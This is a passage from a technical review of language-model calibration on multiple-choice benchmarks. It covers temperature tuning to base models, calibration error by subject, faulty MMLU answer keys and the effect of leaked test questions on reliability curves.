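| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 24.7 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 22.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
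| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 12.8 |

The MMLU results don't distinguish the families, because averaging ECE over 57 small subjects gives about 7% even for a perfectly calibrated model, and all the tuned models are close to that. The comparison with the answer key is also somewhat unfair, because MMLU has only about 27 validation questions per subject, which is very few for fitting a temperature from right and wrong answers. The base model provides more information per question because it gives a probability for every answer letter.

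Even a perfectly calibrated base model can be underconfident on the questions where it agrees with the post-trained model. Suppose the base model answers 100 questions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. If the post-trained model chooses the same letter on 80 of them, and 56 of those answers are right, the base model's accuracy on those 80 is 70%, so its 60% confidence is too low. A slightly overconfident base model could therefore produce a better temperature than a perfectly calibrated one, so good results from this method don't prove that the base model lies on the diagonal.

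The method is also rather insensitive to the base model's error. Luo and colleagues tuned GPT-4o, which has no public base model, to three open base models on MedMCQA:

| Base model used as reference | ECE of the base model | ECE of GPT-4o after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.45% | 7.98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.99% | 7.82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.42% | 6.99% |

GPT-4o started at 21.23%. Using better-calibrated base models as references gave better results, but a five-point difference between base models changed GPT-4o's result by only one point. A single temperature transfers the overall sharpness of the base model's probabilities but very little of the shape of its curve.

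### What the questions with disagreement add

Luo and colleagues leave out the questions on which the models disagree because these can push the temperature up without limit, until every answer letter has a probability of 25%. They state that this happens on any question where the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than 25%. *SupportCal* derives a different condition, under which a best finite temperature exists only if the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is higher than their unweighted average.

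Suppose the post-trained model's logits are 4, 2, 0 and 0, and the base model gives the corresponding letters probabilities of 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%. The average logit weighted by the base model's probabilities is 2.0, above the plain average of 1.5, so a finite temperature exists even though the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than 25%. The original rule is therefore too broad, although disagreement between the models can still raise the temperature too much.

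*SupportCal* keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight. If the base model assigns 45% probability to its own choice and 36% to the post-trained model's choice, the ratio is 0.8. The method multiplies this ratio by its average in several other base models. If that average is 0.5, the question counts 0.4 times as much as one on which the models agree. This weighting lowered the average ECE from 6.65% to 5.07% across 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA, and from 7.79% to 5.70% across seven on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. The improvement suggests that base models' probabilities for their second choices also contain useful information.

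Yi 1.5, from 01.AI, is the main exception. After being tuned to match their base models on questions where the two agreed, the versions with 6 and 34 billion parameters still had calibration errors of about 13% on MedMCQA. The 9-billion-parameter version had an error of only 2.7% on MedMCQA but 19.8% on MathQA. Averaging over different orders of the options reduced the 34-billion-parameter version's MedMCQA error to 4.6%, which is much better than tuning to its base model achieved.

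This suggests that some Yi base models gave poor probabilities with these prompts, but it doesn't show whether they were overconfident or underconfident. The MathQA result may have another explanation, because the base and post-trained versions in a typical pair of models chose different answers on 46.7% of the questions, which left only slightly more than half to determine the temperature.

### How much of the evidence is independent

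Many recent papers state that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but they often cite one another for this claim. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Luo and colleagues cite OpenAI as well as Zhu and colleagues, whose most detailed MMLU results come from Pythia models that scored close to chance. Tan and colleagues cite OpenAI and the Xiao and Luo papers. *SupportCal* cites the Luo and Tan papers.

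These papers contain fewer new measurements than statements about base-model calibration. Luo and colleagues report the four pairs of MMLU curves and the three MedMCQA errors. *SupportCal* reports curves for several pairs on MedMCQA, where the base models were "generally" better calibrated. Tan and colleagues measured base-model probabilities on MMLU only for the post-trained models' answers. On free-form answers, they found base models better calibrated than post-trained ones. In contrast, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for reasoning models.

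Xiao and colleagues plot the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B after pretraining and after each stage of the Tulu post-training recipe. The final version had an ECE of 19.5% on a mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenbookQA. They chose this recipe partly because Meta's own post-trained version was already fairly well calibrated in their tests. Their results show that post-training can make calibration much worse, but they aren't a fair estimate of how much worse it gets on average.

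Their plots also show that a single pooled figure for each family can hide miscalibration on individual letters. After they recalibrated the Tulu model, its pooled curve was close to the diagonal, but the separate curves for A, B, C and D were not. They attribute this to biases for and against particular letters that cancel out when pooled. The same could be true of the base models in the table, whose published ECE values don't separate the letters.

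### Overconfident base models and instruction data

The table has a clear entry for overconfidence only for models whose accuracy is close to chance. For the better models, most papers report ECE without a signed gap, so an ECE of 3% or 9% could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence.

Two results weakly suggest that the Llama 3 8B base model is overconfident. It had an error of 9.45% on MedMCQA, but in *SupportCal* the post-trained version had an error of only 3.0% after tuning to that base. If the base model were underconfident, it would be even more so on the questions where the two models agree, and the tuned model would probably inherit this underconfidence, which fits the 3.0% error less well. But the results come from different papers, and a difference in the prompts could also explain them.

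One possible cause of overconfidence is the instruction-like text that many developers add late in pretraining. Heavy training on such text can cause overconfidence. Luo and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained further on instructions and responses written by a language model. Its ECE on MedMCQA was 17.0%, compared with 9.45% for the base model. Another version, trained with repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, had an ECE of 23.3%.

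Smaller amounts of instruction tuning may not harm calibration and may even improve it. Zhu and colleagues trained the original Llama 7B on two sets of instructions cut to the same size, one written by volunteers and one generated by a GPT model. One pass through the volunteers' data lowered the model's ECE on MMLU, but the second and third passes raised it again. The generated data did the most harm when all the model's parameters could change. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, it also improved calibration at first.

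They suggest that the early improvement came from following instructions better. If their confidences were raw probabilities, part of the improvement could have come from the model learning to answer with a letter. The later deterioration is more relevant to late pretraining data, because it suggests that repetition matters as well as content. Developers might avoid most of the deterioration by mixing instructions into a large and varied body of text and showing the model each one only once or twice.

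The low letter totals that Müller and colleagues found also suggest that recent base models haven't simply turned into assistants. But a model that doesn't follow the format could still have become overconfident in its choice among the letters.

None of these experiments isolates the late stage of pretraining. A direct test would compare the signed gaps of one model's checkpoints from just before and just after that stage, using the same questions and prompt. It would also need a version of the model trained through the same stage without the instruction-like text, because the extra training alone could change calibration.

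## How subject, faulty answer keys and leaked questions change the curve

A pooled MMLU curve combines 57 subjects of very different sizes. Professional law supplies 1,534 of the roughly 14,000 test questions and moral scenarios 895, together about 17% of the total. Abstract algebra supplies 100, less than 1%. A base model's curve can therefore be close to the diagonal overall but far from it in the subject a user cares about.

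An error in the answer key makes a model that knows the right answer look overconfident. Test questions that have leaked into the training data can make a model look better calibrated than it would be on new questions.

### GPT-3 by subject

Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's confidence with its accuracy in all 57 subjects and found the gaps of up to 24 points described earlier. They plot the subjects and single out elementary mathematics, where the zero-shot RMS calibration error was 19.4%. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an RMS error of about 7% by chance on that subject's 378 questions, so GPT-3 was probably miscalibrated there.

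The direction of the error is less clear. GPT-3 got only 29.9% of the elementary mathematics questions right with five examples, and it probably did no better without them. If the confidences were renormalised, they were all at least 25%, which leaves almost no room for underconfidence, so the error must have been mainly overconfidence. But if they were raw probabilities, an average confidence of 10% would produce an error of about the same size through underconfidence.

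GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation, and it also did badly in professional law and moral scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 learned facts more easily than procedures. It could state the rule for the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A model like this might recognise a type of question without being able to work out the answer, which could make it overconfident.

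Newer models' confidence seems to be a better guide to where they are weak. *GreekMMLU* (2026), an exam benchmark built from Greek sources, reports the correlation between confidence and accuracy for 11 models given five solved examples. It is at least 0.95 for the Llama 3.1 family, about 0.87 to 0.93 for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and 0.46 for Llama 2 7B. The paper concludes from the highest correlations that confidence reflects the true probability of a right answer, but that conclusion is too strong because a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, as noted for GPT-3.

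### What a subject pattern looks like in a post-trained model

He and colleagues print an ECE for every MMLU subject, but only for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a post-trained model. Their figures do not describe base models. They do show how widely one model's error can vary between subjects, and how much of that variation chance can explain. The last column below uses the rough formula from the section on calibration error, with ten bins:

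| Subject | Questions | ECE of Llama 2 Chat 70B | ECE from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 37.3% | 4% |
| Virology | 166 | 34.9% | 8% |
| Econometrics | 114 | 34.4% | 10% |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 31.3% | 3% |
| College physics | 102 | 29.2% | 11% |
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 25.4% | 6% |
| College chemistry | 100 | 14.5% | 11% |
| Marketing | 234 | 6.5% | 7% |
| High school psychology | 545 | 5.5% | 5% |
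| High school government and politics | 193 | 5.1% | 8% |

The errors at the top are far too large to be due to chance, while the bottom three could come from a perfectly calibrated model. College chemistry is only slightly above the chance level. The average subject ECE is 20% in science and mathematics, 16% in the humanities and 13% in the social sciences.

Much of this pattern may reflect difficulty. Suppose a model is 85% confident in every subject. Its ECE is about 5% where it gets 80% of the questions right and 45% where it gets 40% right, so ranking the subjects by ECE is the same as ranking them by accuracy. A base model whose confidence falls on hard subjects wouldn't show this pattern.

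He and colleagues also tried to correct the chat model's calibration using its base version. For each subject, they used five questions to choose the temperature that brought the chat model's letter probabilities closest to the base model's. This reduced the ECE in professional law from 31.3% to 4.8%, so the base model's confidence in law was probably close to its accuracy. In moral scenarios, the ECE was still 17.7% after the correction.

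Five questions are very few for this purpose, though. In high school biology, the same method raised the ECE from 8.6% to 19.0%. In four subjects, including high school mathematics and abstract algebra, it gave exactly the same ECE as a temperature fitted to the correct answers. Both fits had probably reached the same limit, where every letter gets a probability close to 25%, so we can learn almost nothing about the base model from the results for those subjects.

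### Direct measurements of base models

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of a base model, LLaMA 13B, on 16 MMLU subjects from computing, medicine and business. They included one solved example in each prompt, renormalised the probabilities of the answer letters and averaged them over ten prompts that differed only in the example. Expected calibration error ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing.

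With ten evenly filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 6% in biology and 7% in marketing by chance, so the marketing result is not evidence of miscalibration. The biology result is below that level, which suggests that the researchers used fewer bins or that most of the answers fell into a few of them. Most subjects also had a large error in at least one bin, but this is common in bins with only a few answers.

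The chat model's ECE in the same 16 subjects ranges from 6.5% to 28.3%. Marketing is its best-calibrated subject and LLaMA 13B's worst. The two models differ in size and generation as well as in post-training, but one model's pattern clearly can't be used to predict the other's.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues also tested whether a probability threshold chosen for one subject works in another. For each subject, they set the threshold so that the options above it would include the right answer 90% of the time. This took an average of 2.4 of the four options per question in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic, where the model could hardly rule anything out. When they applied the threshold from high school computer science to business ethics, the options above it included the right answer only about 83% of the time.

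This drop doesn't prove miscalibration, because even a calibrated model gives the right option a low probability more often on a harder subject, so a fixed threshold excludes that option more often. Anyone who uses such a threshold still needs to check it separately for each subject.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested newer base models on MMLU as a whole, without solved examples. They measured ECE over every answer option and found 4.0% for Qwen3 30B, 6.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.3% for Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure is more than ten times the 0.50% reported in *Mind the Gap*. A small sample may partly explain the difference. All six base-model accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285 (Llama's 62.81%, for example, is 179/285), which would fit a test with five questions per subject. Chance would then account for roughly two points of the error. Raw probabilities, if the researchers used them,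 could account for more. Five questions per subject would also be far too few to break the results down by subject.

### How to compare subjects

For a subject with 100 questions, the signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) is more useful than ECE. Chance alone produces a signed gap of about 3.5 points on average, compared with an ECE of about 11%, because the signed gap averages all the answers together instead of splitting them into ten groups. It also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, although overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

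Even with signed gaps, two subjects of this size have to differ by about 12 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The threshold is higher if a subject was chosen for being the most extreme of the 57.

Combining similar subjects reduces the ECE that arises by chance. Elementary, high school and college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school statistics together have 1,064 questions, which lowers it to about 3%. It is best to choose such groups before looking at the results.

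### Calculation, law and moral scenarios in base models

There is little direct evidence on these subjects. Kumar, Lu and colleagues tested 16 subjects, but not law, moral scenarios or mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues report a calibration error for elementary mathematics, but it could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence.

If a base model departs from the diagonal here, overconfidence seems more likely, at least with renormalised probabilities, because many models score close to 25% on the hardest subjects and their average confidence can't be lower than that. But large calibration errors aren't inevitable, since log loss heavily penalises confident wrong answers in every subject, including those that need calculation. The wording usually shows that a question needs a calculation, so a model could learn to spread its probability almost evenly across the options when it can't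 do the working.

Each moral scenarios question describes two situations and asks in which of them, if any, the narrator does something clearly wrong. The four options are always the same combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong" in the same order, so a model has to make two judgements and then find the letter for the pair. If it is 80% sure of each judgement, and the two are independent, its confidence in the pair should be only 64%. Because the options are fixed, a preference for one letter also pushes the model's answers to all 895 questions towards the same verdict, which makes shuffling the options especially useful.

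Professional law would be the easiest of these subjects to check, because its 1,534 questions are enough for a separate reliability curve. Anyone who has saved a base model's answer-letter probabilities for MMLU could plot one in minutes.

### How a wrong answer key bends the curve

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 99% confidence and gets 99% of them right. If 60 of the answer keys are wrong, the model gets credit for about 931 of the 940 questions with correct keys and almost none of the other 60. Its measured accuracy is about 93%, so a perfectly calibrated model looks six points overconfident.

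More generally, let p be the true probability that an answer is right and e the share of wrong keys. If a wrong key is equally likely to name any of the three wrong letters, and keys are no more likely to be wrong on hard questions than on easy ones, the measured accuracy is:

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)/3

| True share of right answers | Measured with 1.4% wrong keys | With 6% | With 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
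| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 48% | 39% |
| 70% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 88.8% | 84.8% | 61.4% |
| 99% | 97.6% | 93.1% | 66.4% |

Faulty answer keys distort the calibration curve more at higher confidence, and they don't affect a model that guesses. They therefore matter more as models improve and more of their answers fall in the top confidence bin.

An earlier section showed that random wrong answers in the training text have the opposite effect, making a model slightly underconfident at the top of the curve. If the training text and the test key contain errors at the same rate, the two effects cancel and the curve lies on the diagonal, because the model's confidence then matches how often its answers agree with the key, including the key's mistakes.

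### How many MMLU keys are wrong

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. The result is MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 questions with a note on each fault. The first release covered 30 subjects, and version 2.0 covers all 57. Weighting the subjects by size, they estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty in some way:

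| Fault | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| The question is unclear or lacks context | 2.47% |
| More than one option is correct | 1.54% |
| The key names the wrong option | 1.42% |
| No option is correct | 0.62% |
| The options are unclear | 0.44% |

These faults affect calibration differently. If two options are equally correct, a good model might give each 50%. The key lists only one of them, so half of the answers given 50% count as right, and the model still looks calibrated. An unclear question may leave the model unsure. A wrong key is the clearest reason a model would look overconfident when it isn't. With wrong keys on 1.42% of questions, answers that deserve 99% confidence are marked right 97.6% of the time. The 6% in the earlier example is closer to the rate of all faults combined, so it overstates the likely effect on MMLU as a whole.

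Even a small shift can matter for base models close to the diagonal. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 64% of MMLU right, and its average confidence is almost the same. Correcting 1.42% of the keys would raise its accuracy by about 0.7 points, so it would look slightly underconfident. This increase is larger than the model's reported ECE of 0.50%, but sampling error is about as large.

The faults are concentrated in a few subjects:

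| Subject | Faulty questions out of 100 | Of these, wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 |
| Abstract algebra | 9 | 6 |
| Elementary mathematics | 3 | 2 |
| Moral scenarios | 3 | 0 |
| Econometrics | 3 | 0 |
| High school government and politics | 0 | 0 |

Many of the errors probably arose when the compilers converted the original documents. In college chemistry, for example, some questions ran over several lines, and part of the question became option A while the real option D disappeared. In law, the problem is instead that the questions rely on US law without specifying it, and 11 of the 100 have more than one correct answer.

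In virology, a model that knew every answer and was certain of it would have an ECE of about 33%, because the answer key would mark about a third of its answers wrong. Llama 2 Chat 70B had an ECE of 34.9%, so the key may be responsible for much of its apparent overconfidence. Faulty questions also limit the scores of stronger post-trained models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in virology rises from 60% on all the questions to 91% on those without errors, and the largest Llama 3.1 model's rises from 57% to 93%.

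The experts found no wrong keys in moral scenarios or econometrics, so wrong keys can't explain the chat model's errors there. In college chemistry, about a fifth of the keys are wrong, but the ECE was only 14.5%, perhaps because the model was less confident in that subject.

The error rates are estimates. In professional law, 100 questions were checked, so the true share of faulty questions could be from about 11% to 26%. Three annotators also rechecked five of the subjects. Their agreement on the type of fault ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 in human sexuality to 0.96 in formal logic, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

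MMLU-Redux keeps the original answer keys and lists suggested corrections separately, so scoring a model on it in the usual way reproduces the same errors. Dropping every faulty question is simple, but it also removes unclear questions on which the model may have been unsure, which can change the curve for reasons unrelated to wrong keys. Correcting only the wrong keys and rescoring the same answers isolates the effect of those keys.

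### Leaked questions

MMLU's questions come from public websites, and the benchmark has been online since 2020, so a base model may have seen a question together with its answer during pretraining. If so, it will likely put nearly all its probability on the right letter. These confident, correct answers fall in the top bin, close to the diagonal.

Leaked questions can hide overconfidence. Suppose the top confidence bin contains 100 answers to unfamiliar questions, with an average confidence of 97%, and 85 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 12 points. Now add 200 memorised answers at 99% confidence, all of them right. Average confidence becomes 98.3% and accuracy 95%, so the gap shrinks to 3.3 points. The model is still just as overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, which are the ones that matter to a user.

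Leaked questions can worsen the calibration curve as well as improve it. A model that has partly memorized an answer might give it a probability of 70%, and if such answers are always right, the model will look underconfident.

OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its reported results. That was reasonable, but it means there is no published BIG-bench calibration plot for GPT-4 to compare with Anthropic's curves. GPT-4's published plot uses MMLU.

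Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3 for memorisation of MMLU. They reasoned that a memorised question should be highly predictable to the model and usually answered correctly, so subjects with more predictable questions should have higher accuracy. Instead, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated across subjects, at −0.43 without examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. They also note that most of the questions came from sources that print the answers on a separate page. This is some evidence against widespread memorisation in GPT-3. But the test has only one data point per subject, so it could easily miss a few hundred leaked questions, and it doesn't cover models trained after MMLU's release.

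Gema and colleagues found that, in professional law and formal logic, some later models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised these questions in pretraining. But most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several correct options, and a model can match the key on those without having seen it, which seems at least as likely an explanation.

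Questions with a wrong key are a better test of memorisation, since a model is unlikely to choose the wrong option unless it has seen the key or makes the same mistake. Virology has the most of these questions. The two accuracies above imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the key on roughly 37% of the faulty virology questions. Many of these matches could come from questions that are unclear but have a correct key, so the figure is weak evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answers.

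Memorisation can also hide the effect of faulty keys. A model that has memorised a wrong key is marked correct for repeating it, so its curve may look better than that of a model that gives the right answer.

The most convincing check for leaked questions is to redraw the calibration curve using questions that can't have been in the model's training data. *GreekMMLU* keeps some of its questions private and compares models' scores on the private and public parts. The same split would work for calibration if the two parts are equally difficult and large enough. Reordering the answer options is easier, but it can't detect whether a model has memorized the text of the right answer rather than just its letter.

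### Harder questions with up to ten options

MMLU-Pro was created partly because MMLU had become easy for strong models. According to *SConU* (2025), it expands MMLU questions from four options to ten and adds questions from a science website and two other datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench. Having ten options lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to 10%, which leaves more room to test whether a model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong.

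As reported earlier, the Gemma 3 12B base model had an ECE of only 2.4% on MMLU-Pro, although it got fewer than half of the questions right. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so chance alone would produce an ECE of about 1% on the full set. The model's calibration error is probably real but small. This is evidence that good calibration isn't limited to four-option exams or to questions a model finds easy, although it comes from a single model.

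It is weaker evidence against memorisation. Many of the questions come from MMLU, so a model that remembers the text of a correct answer can still pick it out from ten options. Remembering only the answer's letter doesn't help if the option has moved.

The longer list also makes the measurement harder in several ways:

- The labels run from A to J, so they include "I", which, like "A", is also a common word and can pick up raw probability from ordinary sentences.
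- Five solved examples can show at most half of the ten letters as correct answers.
- Averaging over cyclic shifts takes ten runs per question instead of four.
- Some questions have fewer than ten options, so the lowest possible confidence varies. As with BIG-bench, it is safer to draw separate curves for different numbers of options.

MMLU-Pro is clearly better than MMLU for comparing subjects. It has only 14 subjects, with about 860 questions each on average, so chance alone produces an ECE of about 4% in a typical subject, compared with 11% in MMLU's smallest ones. A base model that was ten points overconfident in law or mathematics would be easy to detect.
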